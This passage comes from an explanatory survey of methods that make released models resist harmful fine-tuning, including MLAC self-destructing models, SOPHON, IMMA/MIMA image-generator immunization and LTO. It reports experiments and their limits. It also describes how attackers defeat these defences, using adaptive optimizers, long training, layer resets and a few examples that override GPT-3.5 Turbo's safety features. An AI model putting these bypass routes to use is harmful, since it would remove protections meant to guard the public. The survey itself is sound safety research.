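Here θ stands for the released weights, θᵣ for random weights, and *D*ₙ for a set of *n* labelled examples of the harmful task. Procedure *f* starts from the given weights and trains on *D*ₙ, and *M* scores the resulting model, for instance by its accuracy. The attacker's result and the random network's result are each the best that any procedure in *F* can achieve.

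Suppose an attacker has 100 labelled examples. The best fine-tuning of an ordinary pre-trained model reaches 85% accuracy, and the best training from random weights reaches 70%, so the pre-trained model gives the attacker a head start of 15 points. After task blocking, the best fine-tuning of the released model reaches only 69%. The head start is now −1 point, so the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model. An ideal self-destructing model gives a head start of zero or less. Since the head start depends on the number of examples, *n*, the full measure averages it over several dataset sizes. Ding and colleagues later used a very similar comparison to score non-transferable pruning.

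A score far below zero would protect the public little better than zero, because an attacker can always start again from random weights and get the 70%. If *F* includes that option, the first maximum can't be smaller than the second, so zero is the best score a defender can achieve.

The computation measure fixes a level of performance *p* and asks how much work the released model saves in reaching it:

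*E*ₚ(θ) = *C*(*F*, θᵣ, *p*) − *C*(*F*, θ, *p*).

*C* is how much work it takes to search *F* until some model reaches *p*, which could be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, settings tried or hours. If reaching 80% accuracy takes 20,000 training steps from random weights and 1,000 from the released ones, the released weights save 19,000 steps. Blocking should reduce that saving to zero.

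The second measure is needed because the data measure can miss a model's advantage over a random network when data is plentiful. With enough examples, the random network may also reach 85%, so the data measure would be close to zero even for an unprotected model, although that model would still save the attacker a lot of computing.

Henderson and colleagues tested only the data measure and left the computation measure for later work. Whether this matters depends on how easily an attacker can get examples. An attacker who wants a chatbot to stop refusing can have the model write the examples, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, and will mainly care about how much computation the training takes. Detecting a hidden attribute of real people requires correctly labelled cases, which may be scarce.

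Small datasets can also be enough to do harm. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Henderson described separate experiments in which ten harmful examples and 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A defence that works only against attackers with little data would still be useful if it stopped attacks like these.

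### Adversarial censoring

Henderson and colleagues' training method extends an older technique for removing sensitive information from a network's representations. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) used the technique for fairness and privacy. In one experiment, they wanted a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with as little information as possible about the person's gender in its representation. In another, they removed surnames printed on pictures of faces.

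Their method trains two networks against each other. An encoder, which does the job of a feature extractor, turns the input into a representation. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the sensitive attribute from that representation. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and changing the encoder to make them worse. A representation that was the same for every input would defeat any adversary, so the encoder also has to support the intended task. Leaving out an optional term for reconstructing the input, the encoder's training reduces

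(loss on the intended task) − (adversary's loss on the sensitive attribute).

The two networks are hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey note that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients, and one that is too bad gives it uninformative ones.

Defeating the adversary does not mean that the information has gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on Twitter messages for two tasks: predicting the sentiment of a message, and predicting whether it mentioned another user. During training they used an adversary to remove the writer's race, gender or age group. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its representations. The new classifier did better than chance in every case:

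| Intended task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial removal took away less than two points for gender. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weighting and several adversaries at once. These changes helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information.

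The encoder had learned to defeat the particular adversary it trained with, so a new adversary could find information the first had missed. Even the new adversary was fairly weak, since it could only train a classifier on frozen representations. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also retrain the encoder, and adversarial censoring does not train the encoder to resist that.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

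Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) lets the adversary fine-tune the network before the defender measures how well it predicts the harmful task. The network has a feature extractor with weights θ and two alternative final layers, or heads, one for the desired task and one for the harmful task. MLAC starts from a pre-trained feature extractor and repeats the following round many times.

1. The defender picks a fine-tuning procedure at random from a set meant to imitate the attacker's *F*. An example is *K* steps of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.
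2. It draws a batch of examples of the desired task, batches of the harmful task for the simulated attacker to train on, and a further harmful batch for testing.
3. In the inner loop, it fine-tunes a copy of the feature extractor and the harmful head for *K* steps on the harmful task, keeping the weights from every step along the way.
4. It tests each of these *K* models on the further harmful batch, which gives the losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K.
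5. It measures the loss on the desired task, ℓ_d, using the feature extractor as it was before the inner loop.
6. In the outer loop, it updates the feature extractor by θ ← θ − η ∇(ℓ_d − average of ℓ₁ … ℓ_K), where η is a learning rate.
7. It adjusts the simulated attacker's starting head and learning rate in the opposite direction, to make the average harmful loss smaller.
8. It adjusts the desired head to make ℓ_d smaller.

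The sixth step updates θ to block learning of the harmful task. Suppose *K* is 4, the desired loss is 0.40, and the harmful losses after the four steps are 0.69, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.53. The harmful losses fall because the simulated attacker is learning. Their average is 0.62, so the quantity to reduce is 0.40 − 0.62 = −0.22. If an update raises the average to 0.68 and leaves the desired loss unchanged, this quantity falls to −0.28. The same fine-tuning would have achieved less starting from the new θ.

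Without the desired loss, training could satisfy the objective by ruining the whole network. The desired task is the only counterweight to this.

The seventh step keeps the simulated attacker strong. If the attacker's learning rate were fixed, training could find weights that resist only that rate. The harmful head also carries over between rounds and keeps improving, so each inner loop starts with a well-trained head. Even a few simulated steps may therefore resemble a late stage of a real attack.

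Henderson and colleagues explain the aim by describing the loss as a landscape in which gradient descent moves downhill. MLAC looks for a starting point from which gradient descent can easily reach a good solution for the desired task, but on the harmful task ends up in a shallow hollow (a local optimum) or on a nearly flat stretch. They acknowledge that an attacker can escape by resetting parts of the network to random values, but this also discards some of the expensive pre-training that was the reason for using the model.

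Edwards and Storkey's method is the special case where *K* is zero. The adversary then predicts the harmful task from the current feature extractor, and the defender does not simulate changes to it.

### Keeping the model from reversing its answers

When the harmful task has only two possible answers, training can raise the loss by teaching the model to favor the wrong one. A model that has learned nothing about the task gives each answer a probability of 50%, and its loss, again minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, is about 0.69. If training raises the loss to 3, the model gives the right answer a probability of only 5% and the wrong answer 95%. Such a model has learned the task very well, and an attacker only has to reverse its answers to use it.

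MLAC avoids this by correcting the simulated attacker's outputs before it measures the loss. A network produces a raw score for each answer, then converts the scores to probabilities. At each inner step, MLAC finds the linear transformation of the raw scores that makes the right answers on the test batch as probable as possible. This transformation, *W*, has values between −1 and 1. If the model has reversed its answers, *W* reverses them back and the loss is low again, so the reversal doesn't improve the training objective.

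The correction also limits how high the harmful loss can go. Setting *W* to zero makes both scores zero and both answers equally probable. The best *W* can't do worse than that on the batch it is fitted to, so the corrected loss on a two-answer task can't exceed 0.69. The outer loop gets its best score when the outputs contain nothing that a linear correction could use, which is much closer to what a defender wants than confident mistakes.

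Henderson and colleagues write that the correction may mildly improve blocking on average across the versions they tried. A real attacker trains the final layer anyway and can presumably undo a simple reversal within a few steps, so an inner loop of reasonable length may already discourage such a reversal.

Averaging the losses over the inner steps has a related weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, in large language models, simply reversing the attacker's loss made it very high for the first few inner steps but left it low later. The average can then be high even though the attacker only has to keep training to reach a low loss.

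### The biographies experiment

To save on computing, Henderson and colleagues tried MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT with about four million weights. BERT models turn text into representations for tasks such as classification and do not write text as chatbots do.

Henderson and colleagues used 397,340 short online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues had collected for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in automated recruiting. The biographies cover 28 occupations, ranging in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors, and the pronouns in each one indicate its subject's gender. Henderson and colleagues made predicting the profession the desired task and predicting gender the harmful one. They meant this mainly as a demonstration, but note that a government might well use such a system to pick out members of a religious or sexual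 minority.

"Self-Destructing Models" first makes the harmful task, identifying gender, harder by replacing all the pronouns in the text with "they" or "their". With "he" and "she" left in, a randomly initialized network could learn the task with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so pre-training gave little advantage that the method could remove.

Many clues to gender remain after such a change. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then tested classifiers on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A simple word-counting classifier still identified gender in 65.5% of cases, and a neural network did so in 68.2%. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most informative.

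The two tasks are also hard to separate, which makes them a fairly demanding test for a method that has to block one and keep the other. Almost every occupation in the dataset has more of one gender than the other. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion, so guessing "man" for every surgeon would be right about 85% of the time. A model that can recognise professions therefore has some information about gender, whatever else the defender removes.

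MLAC training ran for 50,000 rounds. To imitate an attacker with limited data, Henderson and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies not used in training. For each attack, they ran a 50-trial search in which software used earlier results to choose the next learning rate, number of examples per step, maximum number of steps and layers to freeze. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and samples of biographies.

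The search also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by picking the best settings using the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with 20 labelled biographies wouldn't have. Henderson and colleagues think this biases the test heavily against their method. It certainly makes the attacks stronger, but its effect on the head start is less clear, because a random network given the same search benefits too.

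### Blocked and unblocked models compared

After MLAC, fine-tuning the model to predict gender gave nearly the same accuracy as training a randomly initialized network at all four dataset sizes, so starting from the MLAC-trained model saved an attacker almost no data.

Adversarial censoring had no visible effect on accuracy after fine-tuning. This is less surprising given that Elazar and Goldberg had recovered attributes from a censored encoder without changing it, while the attacker here could change the whole model.

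Henderson and colleagues compared MLAC with 0, 4 and 16 simulated steps in the inner loop and found that the number mattered. With 16, the result was close to that of a random network, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000 steps. They conclude that the inner loop is necessary. All the versions also trained on professions, so that alone can't explain why the head start disappeared.

The ratio of 1,000 steps to 16 is less impressive than it looks. The attacker had at most 200 biographies, so most of the 1,000 steps repeated the same texts. With 20 examples per step, 1,000 steps would be 100 passes through 200 biographies. Such repetition mostly makes a network memorise its examples and does little to improve its performance on new ones. The experiment shows that blocking can survive long training on very little data, but it doesn't test an attacker with much more data, such as 20,000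 biographies. The dataset is large enough to run that test.

The plotted accuracies for gender range from roughly 55% for a randomly initialized network with 20 examples to roughly 80% for an unprotected BERT-tiny with 200, so the pretrained model's advantage was not very large to begin with. A leading language model can do far more than a randomly initialized network could learn from 200 examples of any task. Removing that advantage for one task would be much more valuable, and probably much harder.

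The defence would also require much more compute for larger models. With 16 inner steps per round, 50,000 rounds require 800,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, and the outer update has to trace the effect of θ through every step of each inner loop. This is feasible for a model with four million weights but may not be for one with billions.

Henderson cautioned in the article for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the result came from a constrained setting and that the research area was "extremely nascent".

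### Permitted tasks

On the desired task, the MLAC model did better than BERT-tiny when both had only a few examples of professions to learn from. Henderson and colleagues point out that this comparison favours MLAC, which had already trained on professions for 50,000 rounds. The result shows that a model can block gender classification and still be good at classifying professions. However, people who download a general model want it for more than the one task its developer chose.

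The experiment can't distinguish two explanations of the result. MLAC may have removed information about gender from the model and left most of its general language ability intact, or it may have removed most of that ability and kept only what the model needs to recognise professions. Either way, the model would be good at recognising professions and no better than a random network at learning to identify gender. Fine-tuning it on an unrelated third task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, would show which explanation is right.

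The training objective gives some reason to worry that the model will be harder to fine-tune for other permitted tasks. The fifth step of each round measures the desired loss before any fine-tuning, so it rewards the model for doing well on the profession task as released. Nothing in the objective rewards the ability to learn other permitted tasks. A defender could add a loss measured after simulated fine-tuning on harmless tasks, as MAML does. Henderson and colleagues left preserving the ability to fine-tune for other tasks to future work, along with finding a blocked starting point without data from the desired task.

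### Choosing what to block

MLAC can only block a task that the defender has thought of and has data for. Henderson and colleagues compare this to red teaming, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses before someone else does. The developer has to decide which uses are harmful, and task blocking would build that decision into the weights. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the decision can carry biases, but add that developers make such judgements anyway, since the licences of many models already list forbidden uses.

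A more practical obstacle is the need for data on the harmful task. Labelled biographies are harmless to collect, but a developer who wanted to block neurotoxin design would need examples close enough to the real task to train against, and would then have to keep them secure.

It is also unclear how far the blocking extends beyond the data used in training. The simulated attacker and the test attacker used biographies from the same collection, with the same labels. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether a model blocked for gender in biographies would also resist learning gender from private messages, or religion from biographies. The government in their example would more likely want one of those. If the protection is narrow, a developer would have to run MLAC for every variant of every harmful task, and the objective would have to balance all of them against the desired task.

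The attack search covered ordinary fine-tuning and freezing layers, but not resetting layers or adding new weights as LoRA does. An attacker could also infer gender without fine-tuning, because the protected model still recognises professions and public statistics give the share of women in each. Guessing gender from the predicted profession wouldn't be very accurate, but it would be better than chance, and training couldn't prevent it without giving up the desired task.

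In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue that models of this kind remain vulnerable to high learning rates and large amounts of harmful data, because their training does not link the harmful task to the harmless ones. An attacker who fine-tunes hard enough can leave the local optimum without destroying the model's other abilities. They did not test MLAC itself, because they regarded the method of Tamirisa and colleagues as its improved version for large language models. Their argument is still plausible for MLAC, since the attacks in Henderson and colleagues' own experiment used 200 examples or fewer. Wang, Zhu and Wang's own method fits the term "self-destructing" more closely. It trains a model so that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages its general abilities, and an attacker who fine-tunes harder ends up with a useless model.

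## Non-fine-tunable learning and immunized image models

Henderson and colleagues had tried MLAC only on a tiny text model, against attackers with at most 200 examples. Two other groups applied simulated fine-tuning to image models. In November 2023, Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond Yeh of Purdue University posted *IMMA*, which describes a method for image generators. In April 2024, Deng and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, presented SOPHON, which works on both classifiers and generators. SOPHON is named after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technological development on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

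### Intactness and non-fine-tunability

Deng and colleagues call their goal non-fine-tunable learning. Write θ₀ for the original weights, θ for the protected ones and φ for a fine-tuning procedure, so that φ(θ) is the protected model after an attack. *L*_S is the loss on the source domain and *L*_R the loss on the restricted domain. The two main requirements are:

- Intactness: *L*_S(θ) ≈ *L*_S(θ₀). The protected model does its original job about as well as before.
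- Non-fine-tunability: *L*_R(φ(θ)) ≫ *L*_R(φ(θ₀)). After fine-tuning on the restricted domain, the protected model does much worse there than the original model would.

If the attacker does no training, φ(θ) is simply θ, and the second requirement reduces to non-transferability.

The formula compares the protected model with a fine-tuned original, but Deng and colleagues also state a stricter standard in words, that fine-tuning should take at least as much effort as training from scratch. A model can satisfy the formula and still give the attacker a better starting point than random weights. Deng and colleagues count that outcome as a partial success for the attacker.

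### Two alternating loops

SOPHON looks for weights that reduce

μ · *L*_S(θ) − average of *L*_R(φ(θ)) over many procedures φ,

where μ sets the balance between the two aims. MLAC puts both aims into a single update. SOPHON alternates between a loop that suppresses fine-tuning and a loop of normal training:

1. The defender picks a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and a batch size between 50 and 250 at random. The simulated attacker starts either from the whole model or from a copy with a new final layer.
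2. It fine-tunes the copy on the restricted domain for 50 steps of Adam, and tests it on separate restricted data after every step.
3. It combines the 50 test results and updates θ to make them worse.
4. It takes an ordinary training step on source data to repair any damage to the original task.

The published version repeats this 800 times with three simulated attackers per round, for a total of 120,000 simulated fine-tuning steps. To save computation, it leaves out the second-derivative terms, as Finn and colleagues did with MAML.

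### Losses that level off

The third step needs a measure of failure that training can increase safely. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is a poor fit because its gradient grows as the model gets worse. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and its gradient with respect to each category's raw score is the predicted probability minus the true one. For the right answer, the size of the gradient is therefore 1 minus the predicted probability. This helps in normal training, because the updates shrink as the model improves, but when the defender raises the loss instead, each successful update makes the next one larger.

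Deng and colleagues replaced it with inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. Reducing this loss also reduces *p*, but its gradient shrinks along the way:

| Probability of the right answer | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Gradient size, inverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Their second replacement measures the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every category gets the same probability. With ten categories, the gradient for each category's score is that category's probability minus 0.1, so it reaches zero once the model gives every category 10%. Because this loss needs no labels, it suppresses every classification task on the restricted images, whereas inverse cross-entropy targets only the task that the labels define.

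Unlike the uniform loss, inverse cross-entropy can train a model to avoid the right answer, because it rewards any other answer. On a two-answer task, this produces the reversed model that MLAC's correction was designed to prevent. Something similar seems to happen with ten categories. In some tests with low learning rates, the protected model was right only about 1% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 10% for guessing. A network can't be wrong that consistently unless it still contains information about the right answer.

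Diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, need a third loss. They learn to predict the random noise added to a picture, and they generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. The normal loss is the squared error of the prediction, and its gradient also grows with the error. Deng and colleagues replace it with a loss they call denial of service, which is the squared size of the prediction itself. Reducing this loss drives the predicted noise towards zero, so the model removes nothing and the picture stays noisy.

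Training with the ordinary losses sometimes diverged or produced NaN values. Deng and colleagues used the two new classification losses more than 200 times and saw no instability.

### Results across domains and architectures

The main classifier was CAFormer, a network with 54 million weights that Deng and colleagues had trained on ImageNette. They gave half of each restricted training set to the defender and the other half to the attacker, so the attacker had 25,000 images from CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on five restricted domains after 20 epochs. CINIC is a larger version of CIFAR-10.

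| Restricted domain | Trained from scratch | Original model, fine-tuned | SOPHON model, fine-tuned | SOPHON model on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 96.2% |
| CINIC | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 97.6% |
| STL | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 97.8% |

The original model scored 99.6% on ImageNette, so protection lowered the score by 2 to 3.5 points. The attacker would have done far better with random weights on every restricted domain.

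The digit results also hint at how the protection works. Accuracy stayed at exactly 19.6% on SVHN from the first epoch to the last in all five runs, and at 11.3% on MNIST for 15 epochs. Those are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, so the network was apparently giving the same answer to every picture, and fine-tuning did not change that.

The other two restricted domains, for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, were the face datasets CelebA and FFHQ. On CelebA, the protected model's loss started at 0.990, about what a model gets by predicting no noise at all, since the noise has a variance of 1. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning lowered the loss to 0.705, while a new model reached 0.614 after one epoch and 0.479 after twenty. The loss on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500. Results on FFHQ were similar. The protected model's loss on CelebA was still falling when the test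 ended, so longer training might have weakened the protection further.

SOPHON also worked on architectures other than CAFormer and the diffusion model. Deng and colleagues protected three sizes of ResNet and a VGG network, both older designs for image classification. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, none of the protected classifiers exceeded 18.1% accuracy. VGG, the smallest model, had the lowest accuracy on the source task, 91.2%, although it had started at only 95.4%. The smallest ResNet had no advantage from pretraining for SOPHON to remove, since the original model reached 71.5% after fine-tuning and a new one reached 72.1%.

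They also compared three fine-tuning methods on CIFAR-10. The protected CAFormer reached 15.2% accuracy when the attacker trained the whole model, 13.3% when the attacker replaced the final layer and trained the whole model, and 10.4% when the attacker replaced the final layer and trained only that layer. The last result is a clear improvement on NTL, whose feature extractor had been more useful to the attacker than the original model's.

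### Stronger optimizers and longer training

By default, Deng and colleagues' attacker trained the whole classifier with Momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They then tried four other optimizers. Three of them (Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam) adjust the step size for each weight separately. For these three, accuracy was rising at the end of 20 epochs, so they trained for another 30:

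| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta and Adam, the attacker did much better than by training from scratch. Deng and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 13 points but stress that it took ten times the effort, 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four. They also note that the original model would have done better still, but the protection failed under their stricter standard.

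The length of the attack is a likely cause of the failure. The simulation lasted 50 steps and the long attack about 12,500, so training did not directly optimize the model to resist for that long. Hong and colleagues later found that SOPHON performed poorly against labelled target data, which is consistent with this explanation, though their version may have been undertrained. An unforeseen optimizer can't explain the failure, because the simulated attacker also used Adam.

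The learning rate also mattered. At 10⁻², the highest rate tested, the protected model's accuracy averaged 39.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. Some runs evidently overcame the protection while others stayed near chance. Deng and colleagues consider this rate too high for fine-tuning, and the original model was also erratic at this rate. But an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result, so the average understates the risk.

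SOPHON held up against all five batch sizes at the default learning rate. A preliminary trial with LoRA was also encouraging.

### Immunizing image generators

Zheng and Yeh introduced the term "immunizing" for training an image generator before release so that malicious fine-tuning fails. Artists could already protect their own pictures with tools such as Glaze and MIST, which add faint noise that confuses models trained on the pictures. But each artist has to apply these tools, and they don't protect pictures already in circulation. Their method, *IMMA*, moves the responsibility to whoever releases the model.

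The paper covers two kinds of malicious adaptation. In the first, an attacker restores a concept that a developer has erased from a model, such as a painter's style or nudity. In the second, the attacker uses a few photographs to teach the model something new, such as a particular person's face. Two common methods are Textual Inversion, which learns a representation for a new word without changing the model, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model to link a new word to the photographs.

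IMMA states the problem as a two-level optimization. Let *c* be the concept to block, ψ the weights that the attacker trains, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ two separate samples of pictures of the concept. The defender looks for θ that maximizes

*L*(*x*₂, *c*; θ, ψ\*), where ψ\* is the ψ that minimizes *L*(*x*₁, *c*; θ, ψ).

The lower level is the attacker's best fine-tuning of the current model. The upper level changes the model so that even this best attempt gives a high loss.

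Running the lower level to completion in every round would take too long, so IMMA takes a single gradient step. To compensate, it starts each round from the simulated attacker's previous weights instead of resetting them. Where the attacker's weights are also part of the model, IMMA copies the attacker's step into the model before making the defender's update, whereas MAML discards its trial steps. When Zheng and Yeh left out either of these details, the attack succeeded.

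IMMA took only six minutes (1,000 rounds) on one graphics processor to immunize a model against relearning an erased concept. But its objective has no equivalent of SOPHON's normal training loop, so it does not reward keeping other concepts intact. IMMA limits damage to them only by restricting its changes to the cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the picture.

### Erased concepts and personal imitation

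For the first kind of attack, Zheng and Yeh used versions of Stable Diffusion from which an existing method had erased one of ten objects or eight artists' styles. The defender had 20 pictures of the concept and the attacker had 20 others. An image classifier then judged whether the generated pictures showed the object:

| | Erased object | Nine other objects |
|---|---|---|
| After erasure | 1.3% | 70.6% |
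| After a LoRA attack, no immunization | 45.5% | – |
| After immunization and the same attack | 2.2% | – |
| After immunization | – | 49.3% |

Erasure alone was very weak protection, since three epochs of LoRA undid much of it. Immunization almost completely stopped this attack, but the model also lost about 21 points on objects it was not meant to block. For garbage trucks, the harm outweighed the benefit, because immunization reduced the attacker's result by 33 points, from 40.8% to 7.6%, but lowered the result on the other objects by 38 points. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this side effect as a limitation.

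Style is harder to score, so they used a similarity gap ratio, which is the fraction by which immunization reduces the similarity between the attacker's pictures and reference pictures of the concept. If the similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the ratio is 25%. For the styles, the references were pictures Stable Diffusion had generated before the erasure. The result depends heavily on which network measures similarity. The average ratio for the eight styles was about 6% with CLIP and about 24% with DINO. People saw a clear difference, however, and all 30 survey participants preferred the pictures from the model without immunization, both for quality and for likeness to the references.

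Immunization protected only partially against nudity. After an attack with 50 pictures, the unimmunized model produced 60% less detectable nudity than the original Stable Diffusion and the immunized model produced 80% less, so immunization halved the amount that remained.

For personal imitation, the attacker had four to six photographs of each of ten objects, such as a particular chair or purse. Immunization reduced DINO similarity by 37% under Textual Inversion, 28% under DreamBooth with LoRA and 12% under ordinary DreamBooth. The DreamBooth figure was negative for two objects, but the attack on those objects had failed even without immunization.

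A second ratio compares how much immunization changes the results for the target and for other personal objects. It was positive in every case, which Zheng and Yeh take as evidence that the model can still learn other things. But a positive ratio means only that the results for the target changed more than those for the other objects, and immunization could still have considerably damaged both.

### Several concepts at once

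A developer would want to block more than one concept, but each additional run of IMMA further reduces the quality of everything else the model generates. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, therefore simulate a separate attack for each concept and merge the resulting models. The merging step keeps the model's response to ordinary prompts close to the original. Because this step is differentiable, the defender can use gradient descent to update the released weights and raise the loss on all the concepts together.

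In tests, the extension, called MIMA, largely prevented fine-tuning from restoring three erased objects. After fine-tuning, accuracy on those objects was 39.0% without immunization and 1.4% with it, while accuracy on other objects fell only from 81.7% to 77.1%. With a simpler version of IMMA trained on all three concepts together, accuracy on the erased objects reached 15.6%. The tests covered groups of two or three concepts, far fewer than a public model would need.

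Later work has tried to reduce the side effects. *GIFT* (2025) reports better resistance than IMMA with less harm to safe concepts. But Li and colleagues included both IMMA and MIMA in the evaluation where they found immunization unreliable.

### When restricted and permitted tasks share features

In most of these experiments, the restricted material looks different from the permitted material. ImageNette consists of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 of 32-by-32-pixel images and MNIST of white digits on black. A model trained with SOPHON may only have learned to recognise each restricted dataset by its appearance and give a useless answer whenever it appears. The constant answers on digits fit that explanation.

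Deng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a defender could use inverse cross-entropy to prevent a model from learning to identify race from faces while still letting it identify gender. This is a harder case because both tasks use the same photographs, so the images alone don't indicate which task the attacker intends. The model would have to lose the features that indicate race and keep those that indicate gender, but many facial features bear on both. The uniform loss could not help, because it ignores labels and would suppress both tasks.

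The nearest published test comes from IMMA's developers. In *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024) describe LTO, which measures the loss on restricted and permitted classes after simulated fine-tuning. LTO therefore directly rewards a model that can still learn the permitted classes, unlike MLAC and SOPHON. In one experiment on celebrity photographs, they tried to stop a model from learning one attribute, such as baldness, while preserving its ability to learn eleven others.

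They scored each attempt by how many points the blocked attribute lost for every point lost on the others. The average score was 8, so LTO usually harmed the blocked attribute more than the others. Pale skin was the easiest to block, with a score of almost 32. Gray hair scored 0.08, meaning the permitted attributes lost about twelve times as many points as the blocked one. LTO also had difficulty blocking blond hair without blocking brown hair, and its effects on gray hair and baldness were closely linked.

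Even where the classes differed more, giving the attacker modestly more data or training time removed much of the effect. In one ImageNet test, the ratio was 9.9 when the attacker had five pictures per class, the same number as the defender. It fell to 2.8 with twenty pictures per class, and to 3.6 when the attacker instead trained four times as long.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which the feature extractor is linear and the attacker trains only a final layer. If the restricted and permitted data vary in the same directions, in the same order of importance, no feature extractor can make learning slow on one and fast on the other. Learning speed in this analysis depends on the pictures and not on the labels, so race and gender classification on the same set of faces would be impossible to separate by speed.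 Real networks are not linear, so this does not rule out success in the face experiment, but it suggests that success on digits is weak evidence that the face experiment would succeed.

IMMA has no comparable test, but its results on other objects are not encouraging. The model got worse at drawing churches and golf balls, which have little in common with garbage trucks. The decline would probably be larger for something that closely resembles a blocked concept, such as an ordinary lorry.

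### What image experiments leave open for language models

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would carry over to language. One difference is that SOPHON only had to stop the ImageNette classifier from learning a new task, classifying CIFAR-10 images. A large language model may already have absorbed hazardous knowledge from its training text, and a safeguard has to stop an attacker from recovering it. IMMA's experiments with erased concepts are closer to this situation, but their attacks used only a few dozen pictures.

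Language also resembles the hard case more than the easy one. A chatbot answers dangerous and harmless chemistry questions with the same vocabulary, through the same final layer, and draws on much of the same knowledge. Crudely applying the uniform loss to dangerous text would push the model towards giving every word the same probability, including the ordinary words it needs everywhere else.

The comparison with training from scratch also means something different for language models. A new network can learn CIFAR-10 moderately well in a few epochs, so SOPHON only had to remove a modest head start. For a leading language model, the gap between the compute needed to fine-tune it and to train it from scratch is vastly larger. Making an attack take ten times as much training, as SOPHON did against Adam, would achieve little if the attack needed very little training to begin with.

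Like MLAC, both methods need examples of what they are meant to block. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* argues that this requirement is unrealistic because developers can't foresee every use of a model. Its own method uses a secret mask and needs no such examples, and the paper reports one of the few direct measurements on language models. On a model with about 1.1 billion weights, full fine-tuning without the mask reached 76.0% on a sentiment recognition test, compared with 83.1% for an unprotected model. On a test of matching questions to answers, the figures were 63.8% and 79.4%. Both versions started at about 50%, which is chance, so the attacker still gained a good deal from fine-tuning on each task.

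## Immunization defined by how fast fine-tuning converges

IMMA's tests compared the pictures an attacker got from immunized and ordinary models after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The tests did not define an immunized model or provide a way to predict which pairs of tasks would allow one. In 2025, Zheng and Yeh, with Cedar Site Bai and Brian Bullins, tried to provide both. They define immunization by how fast gradient descent can learn a task from the model's features, a speed that optimization theory relates to the shape of the loss.

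### Curvature and learning speed

The second derivative of the loss measures its curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as a weight changes. For the one-weight network with loss (2*w* − 6)², the curvature is 8 everywhere. With a learning rate of 1/8, training moves *w* from 1 to the correct value, 3, in one step. With a learning rate above 2/8, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training diverges.

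A model with many weights curves differently in different directions. The Hessian is the matrix of all its second derivatives, and for a bowl-shaped loss the Hessian's singular values are the curvatures along the bowl's main axes. Ordinary gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them. The steepest direction limits that rate, and at the permitted rate the weights creep along the flattest direction. The condition number κ measures this mismatch:

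κ = (largest singular value) / (smallest singular value).

If the loss curves upwards in every direction and the learning rate suits the steepest one, then after *t* steps

‖*w*ₜ − *w*\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖*w*₀ − *w*\*‖²,

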